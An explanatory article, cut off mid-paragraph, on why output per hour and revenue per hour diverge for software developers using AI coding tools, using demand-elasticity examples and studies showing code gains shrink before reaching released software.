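# Output per hour and money per hour: when cheaper software development pays off for businesses

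## What do output per hour and money per hour measure?

Labour productivity is the amount workers produce in an hour. For software developers, that can mean the working software they build or the money it earns, and the two can grow at very different rates. AI tools that write code have made this difference matter in practice for any company that employs developers.

In an illustrative example, a team of ten developers sells appointment software to dental practices. A year ago it shipped 30 new features a month. Now, with AI coding tools, the same people ship 60 in the same hours. The number of subscribing practices and the fee have not changed, so revenue is still $300,000 a month. The lead engineer reports that productivity has doubled, and the finance director reports that it has not changed. Both are right, because the engineer divided features by hours and the finance director divided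 dollars by hours.

### Counting software

The engineer's ratio, output per hour, is close to the official measure of labour productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) handbook chapter *Office of Productivity and Technology* defines labour productivity as real output, a quantity of goods and services, divided by hours worked. For developers, output is functionality, meaning working features that a user can use, so output per hour is the functionality they produce per hour of work.

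Lines of code measure functionality poorly, because one programmer may need 50 lines for a feature that takes another 500, and a good day's work sometimes consists of deleting code. Researchers have often counted lines anyway, or timed tasks, as the systematic review *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025) shows, and after decades of study they still share no definition of developer productivity. Writing new code also takes up only about 15% of an average developer's day, according to *EngThrive* (2026), which describes a system for measuring engineering work.

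Hours need to be measured as carefully as output. BLS counts all time spent on production, including incidental time such as coffee breaks and machine downtime, but not paid holidays. By that standard, a developer's meetings and code reviews count as hours worked. Many software metrics measure output per developer instead, which can mislead. *EngThrive* reports that in the first two months of compulsory remote work in early 2020, pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) per developer rose by more than 20% at Microsoft, while 78% of developers reported feeling burned out. If the burnout came with longer days, output per hour rose by less than output per developer, or not at all.

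Features are also hard to add up, because a new button and a new payroll module each count as one. BLS's *How is output measured?* gives the similar example of a furniture maker that produces 300 chairs, 60 tables and 100 beds, which have no meaningful sum. Statisticians instead add up the dollars customers paid and divide by a price index, so that price increases don't count as extra output. A single software team has no price index of its own, so its dollar total reflects both quantity and price.

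### How the two measures fit together

Money per hour is revenue earned per hour of developers' work. Write R for revenue, H for hours and Q for units of functionality:

R ÷ H = (Q ÷ H) × (R ÷ Q)

money per hour = output per hour × price per unit of output

Q cancels on the right-hand side, so the equation holds by definition in any market. "Price" here is the average revenue per unit of functionality, whether or not anyone ever quoted a customer such a figure. For the dental team, with one feature as the unit, the illustrative numbers work out like this:

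| | Before | Twice the features, same hours | Same features, half the hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per month | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Hours per month | 1,500 | 1,500 | 750 |
| Output per hour (features) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Revenue per month | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Price per feature | $10,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Money per hour | $200 | $200 | $400 |

Output per hour doubles in both of the right-hand columns. When the team uses the time saved to build extra features that bring in no extra revenue, the price per feature halves and money per hour stays the same. When it builds the same 30 features in half the time, money per hour doubles, but the company is better off only if it stops paying for the spare hours or finds other valuable work for them.

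Economists make the same distinction between quantity productivity and revenue productivity. *The UK's Great Demand and Supply Recession*, a study of British firms, describes quantity productivity as the capacity to turn inputs into physical output such as shirts or litres of beer. The two often diverge. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) studied industries with separate data on each producer's prices and quantities, and found that producers with higher physical productivity tended to charge lower prices. It would therefore not be unusual for a team to build more per hour and earn less per unit, although the study compares producers with each other and does not follow one software team over time. Most researchers have only each firm's revenue and an industry-wide price, as *Unveiling productivity and markup bias* (2025) explains, so a firm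 that cuts its prices faster than its rivals will look less productive than it is.

Revenue is everything customers pay. Value added is revenue minus what the business buys from other companies to make its product, such as cloud hosting and AI subscriptions. Profit is what remains of value added after wages, taxes and the cost of equipment. Money per hour uses revenue, so it leaves out the bill for AI tools. If the dental team's tools cost $15,000 a month, the team still earns $200 an hour, but its value added has fallen by $10 an hour.

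### What one more feature is worth

For a manager deciding whether to pay for another hour of work, the value of the marginal product is more useful than an average. It is the extra output from one more worker or hour, multiplied by the price of that output. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Value of the Marginal Product and Factor Demand* uses the example of a farm that sells wheat at $20 a bushel, where a worker who adds ten bushels adds $200. According to the chapter, a profit-maximising farm hires workers until the value added by the last one equals the wage.

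The rule assumes that the farm can sell any amount at the going price. Many sellers have to lower their price to sell more, and for them the extra revenue from selling one more unit replaces the price in the formula, as in Penn State's *Demand for Labor*. Suppose an agency sells ten websites at $10,000 each and can sell an eleventh only by cutting the price of all eleven to $9,500. Its revenue goes from $100,000 to $104,500, so the eleventh website adds $4,500.

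Individual features and bug fixes usually have no market price, as a bushel of wheat does, because customers rarely buy features one at a time and almost never buy bug fixes. They pay for the whole program. The dental team's average price of $5,000 per feature doesn't show what its 30 extra features were worth, since revenue did not rise when the team added them. The features may still have protected revenue, if some practices would have left for a competitor without them. To measure the value of the work, the company would have to compare its revenue with what it would have earned without the work, which it never observes.

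Companies that have adopted coding agents run into this problem. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports on an organisation where code volume had risen sharply. A practitioner there could not convert lines of code into pounds, and treated code volume as a warning signal, "like a canary in a coal mine", rather than as a target. Some teams relied instead on softer signs such as earlier completion, lower staff turnover and more free time. Those benefits are real, but they do not give a value for the price term.

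### Three settings, three kinds of price

What counts as the price depends on how the software reaches the people who use it.

Software built to order has the most visible price. When a restaurant pays an agency for a booking site, the price is the agency's fee. How faster work affects money per hour depends on the contract. An hourly contract fixes money per hour, so at $150 an hour, a feature that takes 20 hours costs the restaurant $3,000. If the agency learns to build it in ten, the restaurant pays $1,500 and the agency still earns $150 an hour. If the agency had quoted a fixed $3,000, it would have earned $300 an hour, at least until a rival offered to do the job for less.

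When software is sold by the copy or by subscription, developers produce features but customers buy copies, and one more copy costs almost nothing to make. Revenue is the fee times the number of subscribers, so new features raise it only if they bring in subscribers, keep those who would have left or persuade people to accept a higher fee. The price per unit of functionality is revenue divided by features, which one can calculate only afterwards. The dental team's software is sold this way.

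Software that a company builds for its own use is never sold, so it has no price. A grocery chain whose developers write a stock-ordering program, for example, earns its money from groceries. The closest substitute for a price is either what the program is worth to the chain, through less food spoilage or higher sales, or what an outside supplier would have charged for it.

Accountants and statisticians often use the cost of the work as a stand-in for its value. Measured output then rises and falls with the input, so measured productivity cannot grow. BLS describes this problem for charities and government services, whose output statisticians often value at the wages of the people who produce it. A company that values its internal software at developers' wages makes the same error. Suppose the ordering program takes 400 hours at $80 an hour, and AI tools would have cut this to 200 hours.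 With the tools, the program's recorded value would be $16,000 instead of $32,000 and the value per hour would still be $80, even though the chain would have the same program.

This setting may be becoming more common. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that smaller firms and single departments of large ones are finding that one developer with AI can serve as an in-house software team. Its writer runs a company of that kind, and the piece makes a forecast without counting how many firms work this way.

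### Demand and substitution

In each of these settings, the effect of higher output per hour on the price depends on the buyers. Price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each one percent fall in price. If a café cuts the price of coffee by 10% and sells 20% more cups, the elasticity is 2. If a grocer cuts the price of salt by 10% and sells 1% more, it is 0.1, because people do not want much more salt even at a lower price. Economists call demand elastic when the elasticity is above 1, where the extra sales outweigh the lower price, and inelastic when it is below 1.

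A demand shift is a change in how much people buy at an unchanged price. For example, a new tax rule can increase demand for software because employers need updated payroll programs. Sales figures alone cannot distinguish a shift from a response to lower prices. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, reports that the real output of software has grown by about 9.3% a year, faster than developers' productivity, and infers that demand is increasing. But the growth could also be a response to falling prices, or any mixture of the two.

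Elasticity of substitution measures how easily a producer can replace one input or task with another when their relative costs change. A baker can switch to margarine when butter becomes expensive, so the elasticity between them is high. A bicycle maker who finds cheap wheels still needs one frame per bicycle, so the elasticity between wheels and frames is close to zero. When the elasticity is below 1, economists call the inputs complements. For software, the question is whether code that costs little to write can replace the other work that goes into a product, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works, or whether the two are complements, like wheels and frames.

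### AI coding tools in late 2026

AI coding tools come in two main forms. Autocomplete suggests the next few lines as a developer types. With a coding agent, the developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads the existing files, writes and edits code, runs tests and tries again when something fails. Some agents work while the developer watches, and others run unattended and return a finished change for review.

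Coding agents have spread quickly. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that 90% of the more than 15,000 professional developers it surveyed in May–July 2026 used agents at work at least weekly, and 68% used them daily. Anthropic's Claude Code led with 39% of developers, up from 18% in January, ahead of GitHub Copilot (21%), OpenAI's Codex (16%) and Cursor (12%). JetBrains sells coding tools, but it weights its sample to match the world's developers. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) gives much higher shares for Claude Code (66%) and Copilot (59%), apparently because it counts only people who already use agents. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out that Stack Overflow's respondents also choose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on its site. The Stack Overflow survey is more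 useful on what developers do with AI. It found that 67% generate code in areas they know well and 61% debug, but only 20% use AI to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Developers have so far used the tools mainly to write and repair code, and both *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* and Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) found smaller gains in finished software than in code.

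## How much must demand grow before higher output brings in more money?

If developers deliver twice as much working software in the same hours, each hour brings in twice as much money only if customers want twice as much software at the old price. If demand grows by less, the price falls, and an hour may bring in a little more than before, the same, or less. The result depends on the price elasticity of demand, whether rival firms have sped up too, and whether the number of hours changes.

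A hypothetical agency builds software to order. Its developers work 1,000 hours a month and deliver 100 features, which it sells for $1,000 each, so it earns $100,000 a month, or $100 an hour. AI tools then double its output from 0.1 features an hour to 0.2. This example leaves out the cost of the tools.

### One agency speeds up

Suppose the agency is the only one with the tools and is a small part of a large market. Like the wheat farm, it can sell all it produces at the going price. Selling 200 features raises its revenue to $200,000 and its money per hour to $200.

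Extra features push the price down more in a smaller market. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), an economic model of firms that automate, gives a rule for a competitive market where customers spend a fixed total. Each firm's revenue is that total times the firm's share of output. The table applies the rule to ten identical agencies whose customers together spend $1 million a month.

| Agencies with the tools (illustrative) | Features sold by all ten | Price per feature | Money per hour with the tools | Money per hour without them |
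|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $1,000 | – | $100 |
| 1 | 1,100 | $909 | $182 | $91 |
| 5 | 1,500 | $667 | $133 | $67 |
| 10 | 2,000 | $500 | $100 | – |

At every stage, an agency with the tools earns twice as much per hour as one without, so each agency has a reason to adopt them. Once all ten have done so, they earn $100 an hour again but must also pay for the tools.

The agricultural economist Cochrane described this process in 1958 as a treadmill. The first farmers to use a new method profit from it, their neighbours copy them, and the price of the crop falls, until the average farmer has to adopt the method just to keep up. Cochrane assumed that demand for food is inelastic and that supply grows faster than demand. Godden (1986), in *Agricultural Product Prices and Farm Technological Change*, objected that new methods take time and money to adopt, and that a lower crop price makes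 this investment less worthwhile. Among the ten agencies, for example, the first to adopt gains $82 an hour, but the last gains only $47 because the price has nearly halved by then. If the tools and retraining cost $60 per hour worked, the first agency would adopt them and the last would not. The last would keep earning $53 an hour, or shut down if that did not cover its wages.

### Every agency speeds up

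Now suppose that every agency has the tools and that all developers keep working the same hours. The market's output doubles, and the price has to fall until customers buy twice as many features. A common way to describe their response is a demand curve with constant elasticity:

Q = k × P^(−ε)

Q is the number of features customers buy at price P, k is the size of the market, and ε (the Greek letter epsilon) is the price elasticity of demand. Let a be the factor by which output per hour rises, which is 2 here. Because hours do not change, Q also rises by the factor a. Rearranging the demand curve gives the price at which customers will buy any given quantity:

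P = (k ÷ Q)^(1/ε)

Multiplying Q by a therefore multiplies the price by a^(−1/ε). Money per hour is output per hour times price, so it changes by the factor

a × a^(−1/ε) = a^(1−1/ε)

| Elasticity ε (illustrative) | Price per feature | Money per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $250 | $50 |
| 1 | $500 | $100 |
| 2 | $707 | $141 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the price has to fall by three-quarters before customers will take twice as many features, so developers who double their output earn half as much per hour. At an elasticity of 1, the price halves and money per hour stays the same. Above 1, money per hour rises, but by less than output. Even at an elasticity of 10, it would rise only from $100 to about $187.

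Rising productivity has reduced revenue in some industries and increased it in others. American farmers can grow more than twice as much food as in 1950 with the same land, labour and capital, according to Macmillan, but people want only so much more to eat, and farm revenue fell. Productivity in computer chips rose even faster, but revenue grew because manufacturers put the cheaper chips into phones, televisions, cars and toys. OpenStax's *Elasticity and Pricing* lists estimated elasticities from 0.12 for housing to 2.27 for restaurant meals, with beef at 0.59 and computers at 1.44. Values between 0.5 and 2 are therefore ordinary, but economists have to estimate software's elasticity from sales data.

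The formula assumes that elasticity stays the same however far the price falls, which matters a great deal when output doubles. If demand instead follows a straight line that starts at an elasticity of 1, customers buy one more feature for every $10 off the price, and they would take 200 features only if the agency gave them away. If the line starts at an elasticity of 2, selling 200 features would lower the price to $500 and an hour would earn $100, compared with $141 under the constant-elasticity formula.

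Elasticity is likely to fall as the price falls. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, models customers who have many uses for a product, some worth much more than others. When the price is high, most uses are not worth paying for, and a price cut brings in many new ones. After the price has fallen a long way, customers have met most of their needs, and further cuts add little. An industry can therefore gain revenue from one doubling of output per hour and lose revenue from the next.

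Demand is often less elastic in the short run than in the long run. OpenStax illustrates this with energy. When the price changes, people can do little at first, but over some years they buy different cars and appliances. A company may likewise need a year or more to find uses for cheaper software and budget for them, so revenue could drop soon after agencies adopt the tools and recover later.

### Competition brings the price down to cost

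If wages stayed the same, agencies would not keep their hours fixed for long. Suppose an hour of work costs $100, including wages, overheads and an ordinary profit. If the hour earns only $50, agencies cut staff or close. If it earns $141, they hire, and new agencies open. Either way, the price of a feature moves towards its cost, which is $500 at 0.2 features an hour. An agency that charges more than that risks losing the work to a cheaper rival.

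Bessen writes the competitive price as the wage divided by output per hour. The hours needed are the quantity customers buy at that price, divided by output per hour. At $500, customers buy 100 × 2^ε features and developers make each one in half the time, so hours change by a factor of 2^(ε−1). More generally, if output per hour rises by a factor of a, hours change by a factor of a^(ε−1).

| Elasticity ε (illustrative) | Features sold at $500 | Hours worked | Revenue | Money per hour |
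|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 707 | $70,700 | $100 |
| 1 | 200 | 1,000 | $100,000 | $100 |
| 2 | 400 | 2,000 | $200,000 | $100 |

Money per hour is $100 in every row. Elasticity now affects the amount of work and, with it, the number of jobs. Customers keep the saving because they pay half as much for each feature. Real markets may divide it differently.

The cotton industry has been at both ends of this table. Bessen reports that output per hour in US cotton textiles rose almost thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed about three times as many hours. The number of production workers in US broadwoven textiles fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Imports caused some of that decline, but Bessen attributes most of the fall in manufacturing jobs to technology and changing demand.

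The $100 wage is itself an assumption. If experienced developers are scarce, agencies that want more hours have to pay more for them. Let s be the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage rise in the hours developers offer for each one percent rise in pay. Setting the price at cost and matching the hours agencies need with the hours developers offer gives a factor for money per hour that covers both situations:

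a^((ε−1) ÷ (ε+s))

When s is zero, hours cannot change and the factor is a^(1−1/ε), as before. When s is very large, the factor approaches 1 and earnings approach $100 an hour. With s equal to 1, an elasticity of demand of 2 gives $126 an hour and 1,260 hours, and an elasticity of 0.5 gives $79 an hour and 794 hours. Hourly earnings still rise when the elasticity of demand is above 1 and fall when it is below 1.

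### Customers want no more features

A restaurant that has a working booking site may not want a second one at any price. Suppose the agency's customers still want 100 features a month and the price stays at $1,000 per feature, perhaps because the agency has signed long fixed-price contracts. The developers now finish in 500 hours. Revenue is still $100,000, so each hour worked earns $200.

As with the dental team, the gain depends on what happens to the spare hours. If the agency stops paying for them, at $100 each, it saves $50,000. If it keeps them and uses them for other work that brings in x dollars an hour, it averages 100 + x/2 dollars per paid hour. Maintenance jobs at $40 an hour would bring that average to $120.

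Once the contracts end and rivals with the same tools offer features for $500, the agency earns $50,000 for 500 hours of work, which is $100 an hour again, with half the staff. Customers would have to buy 200 features to keep all 1,000 hours of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same condition for workers in general, saying that productivity gains can raise employment or wages if demand for the output grows at least as much, and that otherwise firms may produce the same amount with fewer people.

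### Demand grows as well

So far customers have bought more only because the price fell, but demand can also shift. Let g be the factor by which it shifts: if customers who wanted 100 features at $1,000 now want 150 at that price, g is 1.5. The demand curve becomes

Q = g × k × P^(−ε)

With hours fixed, Q rises by the factor a as before, but now the market absorbs part of the increase at the old price. The price changes by (g ÷ a)^(1/ε), and multiplying by the gain in output per hour gives the change in money per hour:

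a^(1−1/ε) × g^(1/ε)

The price holds only when g equals a, whatever the elasticity. If output per hour doubles, customers must buy 200 features at $1,000 each for an hour of work to bring in $200. A smaller shift is enough to keep money per hour from falling, and setting the whole expression equal to 1 shows that the minimum is g = a^(1−ε).

| Elasticity ε (illustrative) | Money per hour, no shift | Demand up 50% | Demand doubles | Features customers must want at $1,000 to keep $100 an hour |
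|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $50 | $113 | $200 | 141 |
| 1 | $100 | $150 | $200 | 100 |
| 2 | $141 | $173 | $200 | 50 |

A shift in demand affects money per hour most where demand is inelastic, because g is raised to the power 1/ε. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 50% rise in demand lifts money per hour from $50 to $113. If competition holds the price at cost, money per hour stays at $100 whatever the demand, but demand must grow by the same threshold factor, a^(1−ε), to keep all 1,000 hours of work.

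The result also depends on how quickly output rises. If demand at unchanged prices grew by 10% a year, it would take about seven years to double. If the tools doubled output in two years, demand would have grown by only 21% in that time. With hours fixed, an hour would then earn $73 at an elasticity of 0.5, $121 at 1 and $156 at 2.

Better tools can cause some of this growth in demand. TPRI points out that automation improves products and makes new ones possible, as well as lowering prices. An agency that used its extra speed to make features more reliable, or to offer something nobody could build before, would increase demand as well as output.

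Demand at a given price can also fall. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, customers' spending depends on workers' incomes, so automation that cuts incomes also cuts spending. Customers may start building software themselves, a possibility Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) examine in *The Customer Is the Builder*. If either effect reduced demand at the old price by 20% while output per hour doubled, an hour would earn $32 at an elasticity of 0.5 and $126 at an elasticity of 2.

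### Software sold by the copy

The cost of developing a program is fixed, meaning it doesn't depend on how many copies the company sells. In *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, Varian calls a fixed cost with a near-zero cost per extra copy the baseline case for information goods such as software. Microsoft's fixed cost for each version of Windows is hundreds of millions of dollars, according to NYU Stern.

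Suppose the same team spends its 1,000 hours on a program with 100 features, and 1,000 customers each buy a copy for $100. The team again earns $100 an hour. With AI tools, it builds 200 features in the same time. If 1,000 customers still pay $100 each, the team still earns $100 an hour.

If the extra features do bring in money, one simple way to model the gain is to make revenue proportional to functionality raised to a power below 1. With a power of 0.2, an illustrative figure and not an estimate, doubling functionality multiplies revenue by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Revenue then rises to about $115,000, either because 150 more people buy the program or because the same 1,000 customers pay $115 each. Output per hour doubles, but money per hour rises only to about $115. Average revenue per feature falls from $1,000 to $574, as it would in a market for single features with an elasticity of 1.25.

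At the new speed, the second hundred features took 500 hours and brought in about $15,000, or $30 an hour. If an hour costs $100, the company would have done better to build only the first 100 and save the time. Before it had the tools, the same extra features would have taken 1,000 hours and earned $15 an hour, so the tools doubled the return on the extra work but did not make it profitable at that cost.

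The result changes with the number of customers, because a feature costs the same to build for a thousand customers as for a million. At $100 a copy and with the same 15% rise, the second hundred features would pay for themselves at about 3,400 customers, compared with about 6,700 without the tools. A company that builds software for its own use has nobody to share the cost with, as Malo and colleagues point out, so each feature has to be worth its full cost to that company.

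Vendors may still add features. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) expects them to put their savings from AI into more functionality and closer integration rather than lower prices, but this is a judgement unsupported by measurement. Adding features would pay best for a vendor that moves ahead of its rivals. If all vendors double their features together, few customers have a reason to switch, and the power that describes one vendor's revenue will overstate the gain for the industry.

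The revenue from added functionality also depends on how a vendor sells it. In Varian's example, Mark would pay $120 for a word processor and $100 for a spreadsheet, and Noah would pay the reverse. If the vendor must charge everyone the same price for each program, the best price is $100 each, which earns $400. If it sells the two together as an office suite for $220, both customers buy it and the vendor earns $440. The word processor alone would have earned $200, so adding a spreadsheet more than doubles revenue, compared with a 15% gain in the earlier example. The spreadsheet meets a need that the word processor did not, whereas the two-hundredth feature of an existing program may only refine something it already does.

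Vendors can also sell new functions to the customers who value them most. When Varian was writing, Yahoo gave away stock prices with a twenty-minute delay and charged $9.95 a month for live ones. But extra features may do little to win customers from a rival if switching is expensive. One study Varian cites found that installing a system for running a company's operations cost eleven times as much as the software. A few extra features, or even a free program, would not make up for that expense.

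### A fixed price in a national estimate

Researchers estimating the dollar value of faster coding usually have no price for code, so they value the extra output at the old rate. For *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in more than 30 million code contributions by about 160,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They estimated that AI had raised the number of contributions by 3.6%. US employers pay $637 billion to $1.06 trillion a year for programming tasks, and Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* multiplies that sum by 3.6% to get a gain of $23–38 billion a year.

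In an earlier version of the study, Daniotti and colleagues estimated the value at $9.6–14.4 billion a year and noted that this ignores any fall in the value of code as its supply grows. The lone agency's $200 an hour rested on the same assumption, but here it covers coders across the whole country. The assumption would hold if demand for code at the old price had grown as much as output.

For small gains in output with hours fixed, revenue changes by about (1 − 1/ε) times the gain. If code sold in one large market with an elasticity of 2, coders would earn an extra $4.8–7.2 billion, about half the estimate. At an elasticity of 1 they would earn nothing extra, and at 0.5 they would lose about $9.6–14.4 billion. The same proportions apply to the later range.

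The estimate can still be a reasonable measure of what AI is worth to the country, because buyers gain what coders lose when the price of code falls. With an elasticity of 1 and 3.6% more code, buyers would spend the same total and get 3.6% more for it, a benefit of roughly the amount Complexity Science Hub calculates. For a gain this small, valuing the extra code at a fixed price gives a fair approximation of the benefit to buyers and sellers together, provided that contributions are a good measure of useful software.

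The approximation gets worse as gains get larger, because each extra feature is worth less than the one before. In the agency's market, valuing the second hundred features at the old price gives $100,000. Adding up what customers would pay for each of them gives about $83,000 at an elasticity of 2, $69,000 at 1 and $50,000 at 0.5.

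## Does more code become more software that people use?

A software company doubles its output only if it delivers twice as many working features, and writing code is one step in delivering a feature. Suppose the dental team adds appointment reminders by text message. A developer writes lines of code and saves them in files. When one part works, such as the screen where a practice chooses the wording, the developer bundles the changes and a short description into a commit, which the team can undo later if it causes trouble. One or more commits go into a pull request, which colleagues review before merging it into the main version of the program. The code is kept in a repository, usually one per project. Every so often the team packages the code as a numbered release that customers can install. A receptionist then has to find the reminders and switch them on.

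The benefit of faster coding can be lost before or after release. Code that never reaches customers adds no functionality, so it doesn't raise output per hour. A feature that customers receive but never use raises output per hour but not money per hour. More reviewers and better tests can help a company release its code, but they won't create demand for a feature that nobody wants.

### From lines of code to releases

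In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through these stages. They studied autocomplete, interactive agents (which the developer watches) and autonomous agents (which run unattended). They identified GitHub Copilot users from Microsoft's internal records, and looked for users of other tools through traces in public code, such as the instruction file that Claude Code reads when it starts.

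People often take up a new tool when they start a busy project, so their output might have risen anyway. To account for this, the economists matched each adopter with a developer from one year earlier who had been similarly active for 12 weeks and had opened a pull request on the corresponding day. Using developers from a year earlier also made it less likely that the comparison group was using the same tools undetected.

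The economists then ran the same test on two products without AI. Commits jumped when developers subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, or first used Docker, a program that packages software to run the same way on different computers. Within 21–30 weeks the gains had shrunk to 14% for GitHub Pro, which the economists treat as no lasting effect, and 23% for Docker, compared with a gain of 109% for interactive agents. Even if Docker's whole 23% came from busy periods, most of the agents' effect would remain.

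The table gives their estimates for weeks 21–30 after adoption, compared with each developer's own earlier output.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
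| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

Interactive agents raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%. Autonomous agents can't publish releases, so there is no release estimate for them. The last column adds up the separate effects. The autocomplete estimate comes from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent estimates from people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers raised its commits by 179%.

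The percentages are also averages across people, so a hobbyist counts as much as a full-time professional. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. With interactive agents, the least active quarter of developers raised their commits by 217% and the most active quarter by 62%. Weighting each quarter by its commits before adoption gives a rise of about 70% in the total. An employer who pays for everyone's output would care more about the 70% than the 109% average.

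The release figures are less certain than the rest. They cover only developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, so they leave out anyone AI helped to publish a first release. They also miss the many websites and online services that go live without a numbered release. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while the estimated gains for Copilot's interactive agent and Codex were about 1% and zero. The economists can't tell whether the difference arose because Claude Code is the better tool or because it attracted more skilled developers.

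Agents tend to write longer code than people do for the same job, which probably exaggerates the gain in lines of code. This can't explain why the gain also shrinks between commits and releases, since a release counts once however long its code is. Developers also did not split their work into smaller commits, since the average number of lines per commit did not fall.

### Why unlimited code would add so little

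Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model of production in stages. At the first stage, a developer writes code. At each later stage, the developer takes what the stage before produced and does some further work on it, such as checking a file, combining changes or preparing a release. If the incoming material grows by a factor of A and the further work stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of

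[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The parameter θ measures how heavily a stage depends on incoming material, so 1% more material gives about θ% more output. The parameter σ is the elasticity of substitution between the material and the further work. Autocomplete helps only with writing code, so any gain at a later stage must have come through the earlier stages. The economists found that the autocomplete results are best reproduced by θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which gives ρ = −3.

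With these values, doubling the lines of code produces 43% more finished files. Ten times as many lines produce 59% more, and beyond that extra code adds almost nothing, because A^−3 shrinks towards zero as A grows and the expression approaches 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59. The surplus code cannot be used until someone checks it and fits it together. If σ were 1 or more, the gain would have no ceiling, because plentiful code could make up for scarce checking.

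Each stage reduces the gain further. The table applies the formula five times, first to the increase in code from autocomplete and then to an unlimited supply of code.

| Increase in | Measured with autocomplete | Model, autocomplete | Model, unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 51% | 54% | 59% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 14% |
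| Releases | 10% | 9% | 9% |

In the model, a developer with autocomplete already gets nearly all the extra releases that more code alone could bring. The 20% gain from interactive agents exceeds that limit, so the agents must also have helped at later stages, for example by summarising changes for reviewers. Help at a later stage increases releases more because fewer stages remain to reduce its effect. Doubling the lines of code raises releases by 8% in the model, while doubling the pull requests raises them by 25%. If future agents can do more of the reviewing and releasing, the gap between code and finished software should narrow.

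The economists call their model highly stylised. It assumes the same θ and σ at every stage, and the low value of the elasticity σ depends heavily on the drop from 228% more lines to 51% more files. If autocomplete led people to write longer code for the same purpose, a shortage of checking explains only part of that drop, and the true elasticity is higher.

The model also holds the amount of later work fixed, although developers who write code faster could spend the time saved on reviewing it. Evidence from companies suggests they haven't shifted much of their time. In *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton classified about 17 million task descriptions from 500 firms. Before the firms adopted interactive AI tools, 54% of an engineer's tasks were coding jobs that needed little knowledge of the company. Afterwards, the share rose by one percentage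 point.

### Review becomes the bottleneck

Someone working alone on GitHub can publish code that nobody else has read. Companies usually ask a colleague to review and approve code, and coding tools don't automatically make that review faster.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by Chen and Stratton, uses records from 718 firms and about 700,000 workers between January 2021 and March 2026. The records came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work. Firms adopted AI at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and trials took longer at some firms. Chen and Stratton compared changes at firms that had adopted AI with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted it. The comparison is fair if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

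Coding assistants (autocomplete and chat tools) raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, and all three increases were significant.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work with data from Jira, a program that companies use to track tasks. A Jira "issue" counts as resolved once the work is live, and an "epic" is a whole project or feature. Both measures rose slightly after firms adopted AI, but by too little to rule out chance. For agents, the results exclude a rise in output of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also checked whether issues had become bigger, which would hide a gain, and found no change in the time that a typical issue should take. Their result fits the stage model well. With the values that Demirer and colleagues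 estimated, 30% more code would lead to about 5% more releases, a gain that Chen and Stratton could easily have missed with their data.

Chen and Stratton estimate that agents had no effect on total employment at these firms and can exclude a fall of more than 2.9%. Their estimate for engineers is also close to zero but much less precise, so a fall of up to 13.8% remains possible. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) examines hiring more directly by comparing firms whose contract reviews let them adopt GitHub Copilot at different times.

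Chen and Stratton trace the missing output to code review. After firms adopted agents, more code reached reviewers, reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that Chen and Stratton updated the paper in November with data up to August 2026, and says it further supports the view that developers can't read code as fast as AI produces it.

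Review may not be the only obstacle. Jellyfish suggests that many teams were already waiting for decisions about requirements and design, and that cautious companies use AI on bug backlogs and maintenance before trying it on features that customers see. Teams may also spend the time saved on tasks of little value, or on more thorough testing, which improves the product without adding features.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a firm that sells customer-support software to other businesses and found a way around its review queue. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year, and the firm put no limit on their spending on AI tools. The paper analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. The average developer opened 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April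 2026, about 2.1 times as many.

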